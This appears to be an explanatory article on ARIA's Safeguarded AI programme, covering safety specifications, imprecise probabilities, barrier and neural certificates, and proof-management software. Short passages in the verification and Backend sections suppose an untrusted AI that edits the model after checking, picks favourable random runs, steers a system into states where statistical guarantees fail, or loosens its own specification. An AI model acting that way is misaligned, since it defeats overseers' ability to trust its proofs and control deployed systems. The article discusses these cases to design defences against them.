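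They start from a method that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. It is rarely possible to prove that a component is safe whatever the rest of the system does to it. Engineers therefore state what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For a component that has state s, receives input i, moves to state u(s, i) and shows output v(s), they prove two things:

if s is safe and i meets the assumption, then u(s, i) is safe

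if s is safe, then v(s) meets the guarantee

Suppose two neighbouring regions of the grid both aim for a frequency of 50 hertz, and a region is safe while it is within 0.2 hertz of that. In each step, a region halves its deviation from 50 hertz and then receives a disturbance from its neighbour. A safe region stays safe on the assumption that this disturbance is at most 0.1 hertz, because its new deviation is then at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz. If the line between the regions passes on 40% of a region's deviation, a safe region is guaranteed to disturb its neighbour by at most 0.08 hertz. This satisfies the neighbour's assumption, so two regions that start safe both stay safe, and this can be proved without examining their joint states.

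Each region's safety depends on the other's, but the argument isn't circular because the outputs depend only on the present state. If both regions are safe now, both outputs meet their guarantees, so both inputs meet the assumptions and both regions are still safe one step later. Capucci and Myers prove a rule for any wiring diagram. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply each part's assumptions, and the parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole.

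A second rule matters more for specification languages. If a detailed model maps onto a coarse one, and the coarse one provably meets a specification, then the detailed model meets the corresponding specification. Engineers could write a safety specification for a battery model whose only states are "low", "medium" and "full", prove that the model meets it, and carry the result over to a model that tracks every cell. The map must send each step of the detailed model to a step of the coarse one.

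Both rules apply to several kinds of system because Capucci and Myers leave open what a "change of state" is. It can be the next state, which gives an ordinary machine; a probability distribution over next states, which gives a Markov process; or a velocity, which gives a differential equation. This makes their framework a small meta-ontology, but its wiring diagrams join systems of only one kind at a time. Engineers therefore could not directly connect the battery's differential equation to the generator's Markov process, the sort of join that Dalrymple's call described as critical.

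For differential equations, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions. Such a function is zero at a system's point of rest, positive everywhere else, and falls over time, like the height of a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. If one exists, the point of rest is stable, so it is possible to prove stability without solving the equation. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) observe in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* that a Lyapunov function amounts to a map from the system to the simplest stable system, which helps explain category theorists' interest.

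A small calculation shows how such functions combine. Let x be one region's departure from 50 hertz, and suppose that x′ = −x + a, where x′ is the rate of change of x and a is the disturbance from outside. Take V = x². Then

V′ = 2x(−x + a) = −2x² + 2xa ≤ −V + a²

because 2xa is never more than x² + a². So V falls whenever it is larger than a², and a small disturbance can cause only a small departure. Now give the second region a departure y and the same equation, and let each region send the other c times its own departure. Adding the two inequalities gives, for W = x² + y²,

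W′ ≤ −W + c²W = −(1 − c²)W

With c at 0.5, W keeps falling and both regions return to 50 hertz. With c at 2, the inequality does not prove stability, and the two regions in fact drive each other further and further from 50 hertz. Capucci and Myers call the decay that the connections use up, here c²W, "slack", and their rule preserves stability only if some decay is left over.

A failed check does not prove that the system is unstable, because the check depends on someone finding a function that works. For example, if the first region receives twice the second's departure but has no effect on the second, x² + y² fails the check but x² + 5y² passes.

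Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work. Their rules cover safety conditions on single states, and they hope to extend them to requirements about the order of events by using supermartingale certificates, a probabilistic relative of Lyapunov functions. The Lyapunov case did not fit their general construction, so they built a separate one for it. A single framework for everything on Dalrymple's list will be hard to find if two kinds of proof about fairly simple machines already need separate treatment.

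### Sets of probabilities

The two regions had exact equations, but a real grid has many quantities that nobody knows exactly. Dalrymple wanted world models to combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, and in his call he named credal sets as an elegant starting point. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its edges) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member).

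*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. The probability of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the credal set contains a distribution for each possibility. Uncertainty about which ball will be drawn is Bayesian, the kind that a single distribution expresses, while uncertainty about which distribution is right is Knightian. Sam Staton leads a Theory team at Oxford.

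Every event then has a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives it. A specification that limits the probability of a blackout applies to the upper probability. Including the mixtures doesn't change that value, because a mixture of two distributions gives a blackout a probability between the ones they each give it. If the set has finitely many corners, a verifier needs to check only those.

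Dalrymple argues that treating all possibilities as equally likely does not, in general, remove Knightian uncertainty, because many spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure. For instance, it is unclear what "equally likely" would mean for all the ways households might respond to a new tariff. His call also listed a third kind of uncertainty, partiality, where a model may give no answer, as when a program never finishes.

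### Two backup units

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, each with a probability between 1% and 3% of failing to start. The hospital's specification allows at most a 0.1% probability that both fail.

If the failures are independent, the chance that both generators fail is between 0.01% (1% of 1%) and 0.09% (3% of 3%), so they meet the limit.

If nobody knows how the failures are related, the general formula is

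P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the last factor can be anything from 0 to 1. Both generators might draw fuel through the same pipe, for example, so that a blocked pipe stops both. The probability that both fail can therefore be as high as 3%, thirty times the limit. This doesn't mean that the generators break the limit, since the true figure may be far lower, but nobody can show that they meet it.

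If each generator fails 3% of the time, independent failures only narrowly meet the limit, because the second generator may fail at most 3.3% of the time when the first has failed. A shared cause that makes both fail on one occasion in 9,000 would be enough to exceed the limit.

Dependence can also arise from ignorance. Suppose both generators come from the same batch, which is equally likely to be good, with a failure rate of 1%, or bad, with a failure rate of 3%. Within either kind of batch, the failures are independent. Overall, each generator fails 2% of the time. If the failures were independent overall, the chance that both fail would be 0.04%, but it is 0.05%, because one failure makes it more likely that the batch is bad. Credal sets in general have this difficulty because they include all mixtures of their members, so a set that starts with only independent distributions ends up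 containing some in which the generators are dependent.

The same issue affects the framework of Capucci and Myers. When they place two Markov processes side by side, they can multiply the distributions, which makes the random parts of the two processes' steps independent of each other. A shared fuel pipe would have to be modelled explicitly, as an input or part of the state.

### Why combining unknowns is hard

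Dalrymple wanted a single monad to handle both kinds of uncertainty. A monad is, roughly, a rule for chaining steps whose results are uncertain. For ordinary probability, the rule is to multiply the chances along each path and add the results. Sets of distributions also have a standard rule, but it can give different answers depending on the order of two apparently unrelated steps.

Suppose tonight will be windy or calm, with equal probability. Households will either charge their cars or not, and nobody can say how likely either is. The grid will have too little power if the night is calm and they charge, and too much if it is windy and they don't. If the households choose first in the model, the probability of a problem is exactly one half. If the weather comes first, the standard rule lets the households' choice depend on it, and the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

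A monad is commutative if the order of separate steps makes no difference. This monad is not commutative, so the order of two lines in a file can determine whether the modelled households respond to the weather. Two teams that write the weather and household models separately might never notice this effect.

Dalrymple asked in an appendix to his thesis whether variable names could solve the problem. Building on earlier theoretical work, Liell-Cock and Staton have written a small programming language in which every unknown has a name. In effect, all the unknowns get their values before anything random happens, and each complete set of values gives an ordinary probability distribution. The households' choices can no longer depend on the weather, so the order of the lines doesn't matter and the probability of a problem is one half.

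If the engineers think households do respond to the weather, they use one name for windy nights and another for calm ones, and the range widens to 0–1. If two components on the same path accidentally use the same name, the compiler rejects the program, because the shared name would link their unknowns.

Different names for the failure rates of the hospital's two backup generators identify two unknown probabilities, but they don't specify whether the generators tend to fail together. By default, the program treats the failures as independent and reports a reassuring 0.01% to 0.09% chance that both generators fail. Engineers who don't know whether the failures are linked have to write that uncertainty into the model themselves, for example with separate unknowns for how often the second generator fails when the first has failed and when it hasn't.

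Exact bounds are also slow to compute. The program has to try every combination of extreme values, which means 1,024 combinations for ten unknowns and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. No method is likely to avoid this growth in general. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two quicker methods. The first moves the unknowns step by step towards the worst case, but it can stop before reaching it, so a safety proof can't rely on it. The second carries lower and upper bounds through the calculation in a single pass. Its range always contains the true one but may be much wider. In one of their examples, the exact expected score is 0 but the second method gives a range of −5 to 5, because it treats two appearances of the same unknown as unrelated.

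The timing tests go up to 13 unknowns. The language handles only finite sets of outcomes, so a battery's charge would have to be rounded. Dalrymple said in his call that he was more concerned with how briefly the language could describe a system than with how fast a computer could analyse it. That is a reasonable priority for a tool that people must audit, but a national grid will have far more than 13 unknowns.

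ARIA also partly funded *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024), which presents a logic for programs that make both random choices and choices with no assigned probability. "Demonic" means that an imagined adversary makes the second kind of choice, so any proof holds even in the worst case.

### Twenty-two projects and one reference work

Dalrymple asked each team to take on one problem that might be critical, and did not expect any team to solve the whole problem. He thought it was difficult partly because mathematicians who model different things don't know each other's methods. The programme would judge teams partly by whether other teams used their results. He set aside up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards.

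ARIA's August 2026 list has 22 Theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. The active ones include work on Petri nets in Tallinn, on multi-scale models in Sussex and on logic for machine learning in Southampton, Edinburgh and Glasgow. The closed ones include a project on string diagrams for probabilistic processes at University College London and Vanessa Kosoy's project on the learning theory of AI safety. ARIA gives no reasons for the closures. The first grants were due to end by September 2025, and teams that wanted to continue had to apply again, so some projects may have closed because their first grant ended.

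The only other project with specification languages in its title, besides Capucci's, is from Pawel Sobocinski's team in Tallinn, which is working on a probabilistic logic written in string diagrams. The programme also partly funded *The calculus of neo-Peircean relations* (2025), a diagrammatic treatment of logic that Sobocinski worked on.

This work was supposed to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for the whole programme. One team would be lead author and deliver it in a second phase, planned for September 2025 to September 2026 with an estimated budget of £1.9m. The document apparently does not exist yet, since Ammann still described it as an aim in May 2026 and ARIA still listed it as the "intended output" in August.

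Both Dalrymple and Ammann compared their hopes for the theory to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which became the basis of the database language SQL. Codd's model owed much of its success to being one simple idea that many kinds of software could share. So far the Theory teams have produced several separate ideas. Capucci and Myers use category theory, as do Liell-Cock and Staton, but nobody has yet shown how to put credal sets with named unknowns inside a wiring diagram of differential equations.

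### Whether any model is accurate enough

One objection is that a proof about a model guarantees little about the world, even if the mathematics is correct. Engineers measure every quantity with some error and leave out things they don't know to be important. By the formula for model error, even small errors can push the risk above a strict limit. To meet a limit of one in ten thousand per day, the chance that the model is badly wrong on a given day must be about that small.

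Experience can hardly establish that figure, because supporting it with 95% confidence would take 82 years without a serious error, and by then the grid would be very different.

The programme's main reply is over-approximation. A world model has to allow everything the grid might do, but it does not have to predict what the grid will do. If every trajectory the model allows is safe, then so is the real one. For example, if nobody knows whether a line can carry 380 or 420 megawatts, the proof can cover every capacity from 350 to 450. ARIA describes the Theory teams' task this way, and the rule for transferring specifications from coarse models to detailed ones is a mathematical version of the same idea.

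But wider ranges make proofs fail. If the hospital's generators fail independently, they meet the 0.1% limit only if each fails at most 3.16% of the time. The engineers assumed a maximum of 3%, so they can hardly widen the range. Wider ranges also protect only against wrong numbers. If the engineers don't know about the shared fuel pipe, no reasonable range of failure rates will make up for it. They could allow for every possible dependence between the generators, but then they could prove only that both fail at most 3% of the time, which is far above the limit.

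The other reply is that a monitor checks incoming measurements against the model. Ammann presents the monitor as an additional layer of defence. It works well for quantities that sensors measure continuously. For example, if the flow on a line exceeds what the model allows, the operators know at once and can switch to the backup controller.

It works badly for rare events. If the hospital tests its generators every week, and each fails 3% of the time independently of the other, both will fail together about once in 21 years. If the pipe makes them fail together 1% of the time, ten times the limit, the tests would still take almost two years, on average, to reveal a joint failure. A pressure gauge on the pipe would reveal the problem sooner, but engineers would install one only if they had thought of the pipe, and then they would have put it in the model.

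The objection is therefore weaker for grid frequency, where the physics is well known and the sensors are fast, than for claims about rare combinations of failures, which cause many blackouts. Ammann seems to accept part of the objection for scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, where even the causes are uncertain. For these, she writes, the programme may have to verify that models are consistent instead of correct. A consistency check can show that two models contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, but two models that agree may both be wrong.

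## How a system is checked against its specification

A world model and a specification state what has to be proved about the dispatcher. In Dalrymple's plan, an untrusted AI system searches for the proof, and the proof checker determines whether it is valid. He relied on the idea of a certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with its answer so that a program simple enough to verify by hand can check the answer.

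Suppose a company wants to inspect 50 substations over Monday and Tuesday, without inspecting two directly connected substations on the same day. If this is possible, a certifying algorithm outputs "yes" and a schedule, and the checker confirms that every line joins a Monday substation to a Tuesday one. If it is impossible, the algorithm outputs "no" and a closed loop with an odd number of substations, such as three that all connect to each other. The days would have to alternate around the loop, which can't happen with an odd number. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to assign 50 substations to two days, and this one loop rules out all of them. A safety claim resembles the "no" answer because it covers every trajectory the model allows.

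The check doesn't depend on how the loop was found, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. But an accepted proof applies only to the exact statement that the checker received. An AI that could edit the model, or replace the dispatcher's network after the check, could get an unsafe system into use without the checker making any error. The model, the specification, the other assumptions and the checker form the trust base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to make up most of the trust base as AI systems take over more of the search.

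### A barrier certificate

Dalrymple listed at least eight kinds of certificate and wanted one language to cover as many as possible, so that an AI could use any valid argument. Barrier certificates are among the easiest to understand fully.

Suppose the engineers summarise the strain on the grid as a risk level from 0 to 10. While the dispatcher is in control, the level changes every five minutes, rising by one with probability 0.4 and falling by one with probability 0.6. The episode ends if the level reaches 0, where it then stays, and there is a blackout if it reaches 10. The level is now 2, and the engineers want an upper limit on the probability that it ever reaches 10.

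A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

the average of B one step after x is at most B(x), for every safe state x

If all three hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start.

To see why, suppose the grid's state stops changing once it becomes unsafe. By the third condition, the average of B never grows, so it stays at or below B(start). The average is also at least the probability that a blackout has already happened, because B is at least 1 if one has and is never negative otherwise. The probability of a blackout by any given time, however distant, is therefore at most B(start).

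A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, such as a gambler's money in a casino. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which ARIA partly funded, describes a rule of this form as the most basic certificate for bounding a probability.

For the risk level, B(x) = 1.5^(x−10) works. It is never negative and equals 1 at level 10. From any level between 1 and 9, its average after one step is

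0.4 × 1.5^(x−9) + 0.6 × 1.5^(x−11) = (0.6 + 0.4) × 1.5^(x−10) = B(x)

so it doesn't rise. At level 2 it is 1.5⁻⁸, and the probability of a blackout is at most 3.9%.

The same line of algebra would work for a scale with a million levels. The main alternative is to replace the model with a finite approximation, prove how far the two can differ, and use existing software to check the approximation state by state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) explains that this method is automatic and reliable, but the number of states tends to explode as the system grows. A certificate avoids the need to check every state, but someone has to find a function that serves as one.

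### Tight, loose and misleading certificates

The exact risk from level 2 is 2.2%. The certificate overstates it because B is about 1.7% at level 0, where a blackout is no longer possible. The function (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) also meets the three conditions, but it is 0 at level 0 and gives the exact 2.2%. The much simpler function x/10 meets them too, but it only certifies that the risk is at most 20%. If the specification allowed a risk of 5%, an AI that found only x/10 would have a correct proof, but the proof wouldn't show the engineers that the system met the specification.

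Abate and colleagues point out that the exact risk from each state always satisfies the conditions. Every such problem therefore has a perfect certificate, but writing it down requires already knowing the answer. In practice, the search is for a function that is simple enough to find and check and still gives a bound below the limit.

If the engineers misjudged the upward probability and it is really 0.45, the risk from level 2 is 7.7%, well above the 5% limit. The checker still accepts the 3.9% certificate, because it is valid for the model. With the true probability, B would rise by about 4% per step on average and fail the third condition, but the checker has no access to that probability. The engineers would need several hundred recorded moves to tell 0.40 from 0.45 with any confidence. They could instead ask for a certificate that works for every upward probability up to 0.45. The best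 possible bound would then be 7.7%, and the dispatcher would rightly fail the check.

### Requirements about the order of events

A barrier certificate shows that something bad is unlikely ever to happen. The engineers may also want to prove that something good will happen, for example that the strain on the grid will end. That proof requires another function, usually called a ranking function, which must fall by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

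The risk level x can itself serve as the ranking function. Between levels 1 and 9 it falls by 0.2 per step on average, and it can't fall below zero, so it is certain to reach 0 or 10 eventually. Since the risk of reaching 10 is at most 3.9%, the probability that the strain ends without a blackout is at least 96.1%. The ranking function also shows that the expected duration is at most 2/0.2 = 10 steps, or 50 minutes.

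Abate and colleagues prove that the same division of work is possible for a large class of specifications, those whose truth doesn't change if one adds or removes a finite stretch at the start of a trajectory. One shows that the system stays in some region of states with probability at least p, and then that the specification is certain to hold if it does, so the specification holds with probability at least p. They also prove that one can always choose a region that makes p as close as one likes to the true probability, or equal to it if the system has finitely many states.

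The main example is a gambler who starts with 10 coins and bets one at a time, winning each bet with probability 0.51. The gambler has a 67.03% chance of eventually losing everything. No ranking function can prove this directly, because the fortune tends to grow and may never return to zero. The researchers therefore consider only fortunes below some ceiling. With a ceiling of 50 coins, the certificate proves that the chance of ruin is at least 62%. This bound rises to 66% with a ceiling of 100 and 67.02% with a ceiling of 200.

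Many requirements, such as "the level reaches 0 at least once", depend on what has already happened. The standard solution is to attach an automaton, a small machine that records the relevant history, to the model. The requirement then becomes a condition on which states of the combined system recur for ever. For example, the engineers may require that a repair crew keeps visiting any line that keeps overloading. The matching function works like the level in a fuel tank. It must fall on average whenever the line is overloaded and no crew is there, may rise by a limited amount when a crew visits, and must not rise at other times. A line that overloaded for ever without another visit would use up the fuel.

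In April 2025, Abate and colleagues claimed that this construction gave the first certificate that bounds the probability of meeting any requirement in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing the order of events. A month later, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues claimed a similar first for the same broad class of requirements in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), and tested a prototype on random walks.

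Abate and colleagues also wrote software to find the functions. The user chooses a template, such as a polynomial of degree three, and a general-purpose solver called Z3 searches for coefficients that meet all the conditions. For the gambler's ruin, the software used polynomials of degree two to prove in about 9 seconds that the probability lies between 38% and 67.1%. Using degree five narrowed the range to 62.1% to 67.1%, but took 88 seconds. In another task, the gambler starts with 50 coins and has to reach 100 before falling below 10. The exact probability is about 83%. Degree two gave a range of 61% to 100%, and degree five gave 80.7% to 88%.

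The software can also choose a controller's settings and prove that they meet a target. It did this in five small tasks, taking under 13 seconds for each. All the systems in these experiments have infinitely many states, but the requirements concern a single number that moves up and down.

### Training a network to be a certificate

Somebody has to guess the right template, and a polynomial may fit a complicated system badly. A neural certificate is a neural network used as B or as the ranking function. It is separate from the AI system being checked and is usually tiny.

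Abate describes the usual method as a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the network on a finite sample of states until the conditions hold for those states. The verifier then searches the whole state space for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. The verifier is normally an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic formulas.

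For the risk level, a learner that had sampled only levels 3 to 10 might propose (x/10)². This function passes at all of those levels, but from level 1 it rises from 0.01 to an average of 0.016 one step later. The verifier would return level 1 as a counterexample, and the learner would have to change the function. The proposed function would have put the risk from level 2 at no more than 4%, which happens to be true, but it can't prove that bound because it fails the check at level 1.

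The largest experiment of this kind with programme funding was on computer hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained ranking functions to prove properties of circuit designs. This work uses no probabilities, and the property must hold in every possible execution.

One example is a controller for a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties again and repeats. The buffer must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The method builds an automaton that recognises violations of this requirement, such as an execution in which the buffer is never full again after some moment. The network then has to assign the combined states of the controller and automaton numbers that fall with every clock cycle of such a violation. In this example, the trained function counts down the cycles until the buffer is next full. When the count runs out, the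 buffer is full, so the supposed violation can't continue.

In general, the number must never rise, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves one of the states that a violation would visit infinitely often. A whole number with a lower limit can't fall infinitely often without ever rising, so no violation is possible. The verifier only has to check single clock cycles, because a rule that holds for every cycle holds for executions of any length.

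Giacobbe and colleagues trained each network on random executions until it no longer broke the rule anywhere in the data. They then rounded its weights so that the solver could handle the network in exact whole-number arithmetic, which the circuit also uses. Rounding could have made a valid certificate invalid, but it could not have led to a false proof, because the solver checks the rounded version.

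The method completed 180 of 194 tasks (93%) derived from ten designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The leading commercial tool completed 156, and the two academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, completed 117 and 57. A second commercial tool completed none. Further training was necessary in only four tasks, where the solver found a counterexample.

On a controller for VGA displays, the standard network failed all ten tasks because training got stuck before it had removed every violation from the data. Even a network that was 99.9% right would not have counted as a proof. Another version, with one set of weights for all the automaton's states, solved nine of the ten VGA tasks but failed 61% of tasks overall. Enlarging the standard version's hidden layers from 8 and 5 neurons to 15 and 8 reduced its success rate from 93% to 74%. On a serial transmitter, the established tools finished in seconds,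 while the neural method took up to half an hour.

### How small the checker is, and how large the systems are

Ammann argues for neural certificates because they take far less work to check than to find. The hardware experiments support this only in part. Checking a certificate often took less work than proving the property by older methods, but training a certificate was faster than checking it on 97% of the tasks, and more than ten times faster on 46%. Checking was slower because the solver had to rule out a violation in every possible clock cycle.

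The checker was also much larger than the few hundred lines that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind. A mistake in the SMT solver, or in the software that translated the circuit into formulas, could let a false certificate through. One remedy is to make the solver a certifying algorithm too. Some solvers can write out their reasoning in formats such as Alethe and LFSC, both of which Dalrymple and Ammann mention, and a simpler program can then check each step. The solver would no longer have to be trusted, but the translation would still have to be right.

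The certified circuits are common building blocks, such as counters, an LCD screen controller and a serial transmitter, rather than complete processors. Some have enormous numbers of states, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number, but their behaviour is regular and a short countdown often describes it. The probabilistic examples have infinitely many states and still fit in one line. Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of states than on how many quantities interact and how irregularly they do so. A national grid is far harder than any of these systems in both respects.

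Circuits are also easier to model accurately than grids. Manufacturers build a chip from its design file, so the file is an almost exact model of the chip, whereas engineers have to measure or estimate much of what they put in a grid model.

The verifier would have to reason about the dispatcher's network as well as the certificate's, because the third condition for a barrier certificate is about what happens next, which depends on the dispatcher's decisions. Researchers have made some progress by training a controller and its certificate together. Abate cites FOSSIL, a software tool that does this, but also describes an acute need for methods that work on larger systems.

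### Estimates that are right only in the limit

A sound bound is certain to hold in the model, like the 3.9% bound from the barrier certificate. In the later revision of his thesis, Dalrymple also allowed weaker evidence, including estimates that become correct only as computing time grows without limit. He required the methods that produce these estimates to search for the worst case as well.

A "probably approximately correct" guarantee lies between these two. Suppose the engineers simulate 10,000 independent episodes from risk level 2, and 220 of them end in a blackout. A standard inequality then gives an upper limit of about 4.1% on the probability of a blackout, close to the certified 3.9%. The confidence is 99.9%, so there is up to one chance in a thousand that the sample was misleading. Stricter limits need more simulations. To support a limit of one in ten thousand with the same confidence,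 the engineers would need about 69,000 episodes without a blackout.

A guarantee that is only asymptotic doesn't provide even this. Many efficient methods for estimating probabilities move gradually from one possible situation to a similar one instead of drawing each one independently. Such a method might run for a week, sampling only mild winter evenings, before it reaches a rare and disastrous combination of failures. Until then, its estimate of the blackout risk could be steady but far too low. The guarantee is only that the method will find the combination eventually, so the operators can't tell whether a week was long enough.

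Sampling is also difficult under Knightian uncertainty, because there is no single distribution to sample from. The verifier has to search for the possibility that makes a blackout most likely, which is why Dalrymple added the requirement. Unlike a sound proof, this search may miss the worst possibility.

Dalrymple wanted a simple program to be able to check even estimates, so he proposed treating the complete record of a randomised calculation as a kind of certificate. The checker would confirm that each step followed the rules and that the random numbers matched those from a verifiable random beacon, a public source that nobody can predict or control. Without the beacon, an AI could run the calculation a thousand times with different random numbers and submit the most favourable result. The number of runs would also have to be fixed in advance, or the AI could stop when the results happened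 to favour it.

Research on neural certificates is also giving up certainty for scale. Abate describes work by Rickard and colleagues that replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This avoids the slowest step and doesn't require a written model of the system. But the guarantee allows for some states where the conditions fail, so it lacks the main attraction of a certificate. A capable AI trained to perform well might steer the system towards those states if doing so improved its performance, and the samples would then no longer represent how the system behaves.

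### Proofs of software

The programme now applies the same division of labour to software. The usual certificates for programs are invariants and ranking functions, which are closely related to the certificates above. An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A ranking function proves that the program will finish.

Suppose a program divides 400 megawatts between two power stations by repeatedly moving one megawatt from the more expensive station to the cheaper one. "The two outputs add up to 400" is an invariant, since it holds at the start and each move preserves it. A checker can confirm both facts without running the program. It is harder to find an invariant strong enough to imply what the engineers want. This one doesn't rule out telling one station to produce 450 megawatts and the other −50, so a proof of safety would also have to include each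 station's limits.

Real programs can need many such properties, especially if several parts run at the same time. Ammann concedes that it may not be feasible to find an ordinary proof that a complex program of this kind behaves correctly in every possible order of execution. She suggests neural certificates as a promising alternative.

Her evidence of rapid progress is about writing software. She cites MirrorCode, a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This shows that AI can write code much faster than people can review it, which is her reason for automating verification. It doesn't show that AI can do the verifying, because a program can pass all its tests without any human or AI being able to state why it is correct.

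The certificate experiments don't settle the question either. Giacobbe and colleagues used a very small network for the search, and Abate and colleagues used an ordinary solver. Dalrymple's design called for frontier models to direct the search for proofs, which is a different skill.

Unreliable AI is more useful here than in most work because the checker rejects invalid proofs. If an AI finds a valid proof on only one attempt in a hundred, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one about 95% of the time, and the failed attempts will do no harm. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. If the proof needs an invariant that the model never produces, every attempt will fail.

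## The software that stores and checks specifications

A proof applies only to the exact model that the checker received, but the model of a working grid keeps changing as engineers correct forecasts, add batteries and retire power stations. Any change may mean that an earlier proof no longer holds. The Backend, which stores the models and certificates and runs the checkers, has to keep track of these changes and the proofs they may affect.

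In its February 2025 call for proposals, ARIA asked for a professional-grade implementation of the language that the Theory teams were to define. It let applicants choose most of the methods.

### One change to a demand assumption

Suppose the database holds the model of the grid's risk level, in which the level has a 0.40 probability of rising every five minutes. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of a blackout from level 2, and the barrier certificate 1.5^(x−10) proves that the chance is at most 3.9%. An expert on household demand then finds that new heat pumps make the evening peak steeper and changes the probability of a rise to 0.42.

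The Backend must first check whether the expert is allowed to do this. ARIA asked for permissions based on capabilities, which are unforgeable digital tokens that each let the holder do one thing. The expert's token would cover the demand figures but not the 5% limit. Such restrictions matter even more for AI assistants, because an AI that could loosen the specification could avoid having to prove that its work meets the original one. ARIA also required hardened cryptography to keep the artefacts confidential and intact in storage and in transit.

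Type-checking catches some editing mistakes. If the expert types 42 instead of 0.42, the software can reject the number because no probability exceeds 1. It can't detect that the expert typed 0.24 by mistake, because 0.24 is also a valid probability. Spreadsheets offer little protection of this kind. According to Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, an essay on formal modelling with language models, this lack of protection often causes errors, and people have to compensate with disciplined procedures once more than one person uses a model.

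When a value changes, version control records the new value and keeps the old one. ARIA wanted a distributed system, in which each team can work on its own copy, and wanted the developers to build it on principles from database theory.

The remaining task is to find out which certificates the edit affects. Suppose the database also holds a certificate for the hospital's two backup generators, and another showing that the strain ends within two hours on average. The generator certificate doesn't depend on household demand, so the Backend can leave it alone. The duration certificate requires the level to fall by at least 0.1 per step on average. The level used to fall by 0.2 and now falls by 0.16, so a quick recheck confirms that this certificate still holds. The barrier certificate fails its recheck because its value must not rise on average, and it now rises from 0.0390 at level 2 to an average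 of 0.0397 one step later.

To do this, the software needs a complete record of what each proof uses, because one missing entry could leave an invalid certificate in force. The record can cover only dependencies that are in the model. If heavy demand also makes the generators more likely to fail, but the model omits this, the Backend will wrongly keep the generator certificate.

### What a failed check should tell the engineers

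ARIA asked for a counterexample or an informative error message whenever verification fails. Level 2, with its two numbers, is a counterexample to the barrier certificate, but it doesn't show that the grid violates its specification. The exact risk has risen from 2.2% to 3.7% but is still within the limit.

Replacing 1.5 with 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, makes the certificate valid again, but it then proves only that the risk is at most 7.6%. The same replacement in the tighter certificate, (1.5^x − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1), proves the exact risk, 3.7%. An AI assistant should therefore keep searching for another certificate after the first failure, but if the specification is actually false, the operators should switch to the backup controller. The message "verification failed" would not be enough to choose between these responses.

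If the probability of a rise were 0.45, the specification would be false, but no single trajectory could show it. The specification permits blackouts with a total probability of up to 5%, and the most likely route to a blackout, eight rises in a row, has a probability of only 0.17%. A counterexample would have to be a collection of blackout trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than 5%. Such a collection is harder to find than a single bad trajectory, and much harder for a person to read.

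### Several kinds of proof

The call named six existing types of proof or proof software that the Backend should work with, besides any new proof systems from the Theory teams. They include neural barrier certificates, SMT-LIB, Lean 4 and eRHL. SMT-LIB is a standard language for putting logical and arithmetic questions to SMT solvers, and the call paired it with the proof format Alethe. Lean 4 is a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small program checks. Its "language server" reports errors to an editor as the author types. eRHL is a logic for comparing the expected results of two programs that make random choices, so it could be used to compare the dispatcher with doing nothing.

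A certificate of positivity shows that an expression is never negative, often by rewriting it as a sum of squares. A very small example is the identity x² − 2xa + a² = (x − a)², which proves that 2xa is never more than x² + a². That inequality was the key step in showing that two neighbouring regions of the grid return to 50 hertz.

A branch-and-bound certificate divides a range into pieces and gives a bound for each piece. Suppose the engineers assumed that evening demand lies between 30 and 50 gigawatts, and the certificate shows that a line stays within its capacity from 30 to 40 and from 40 to 50. If the expert raises the maximum to 52, both pieces remain valid and only 50 to 52 needs a new proof. A barrier certificate rarely splits into independent pieces like this. The change from 0.40 to 0.42, for example, broke the third condition at every level from 1 to 9.

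Each format adds another checker that must be trusted. The proofs must also be about the same system. For example, one proof might treat the dispatcher's outputs as exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds them. ARIA suggested that the Backend might therefore also turn a verified network and its backup controller into a finished program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the function the verifier checked.

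In the call, ARIA also asked for fast category-theoretic operations on graphics processors. One of these, the double colimit, is one of a family of constructions that glue objects along their shared parts. A national model assembled from thousands of regional pieces would need such operations constantly.

### The terms of the call

Through this call, ARIA expected to fund three to six teams across the Backend and the Interfaces for a total of £14.2m, about a quarter of the programme's budget. Work was to start in early June 2025 and last 27 months for the Backend and 30 for the Interfaces. Applicants normally had to do most of the work in the UK.

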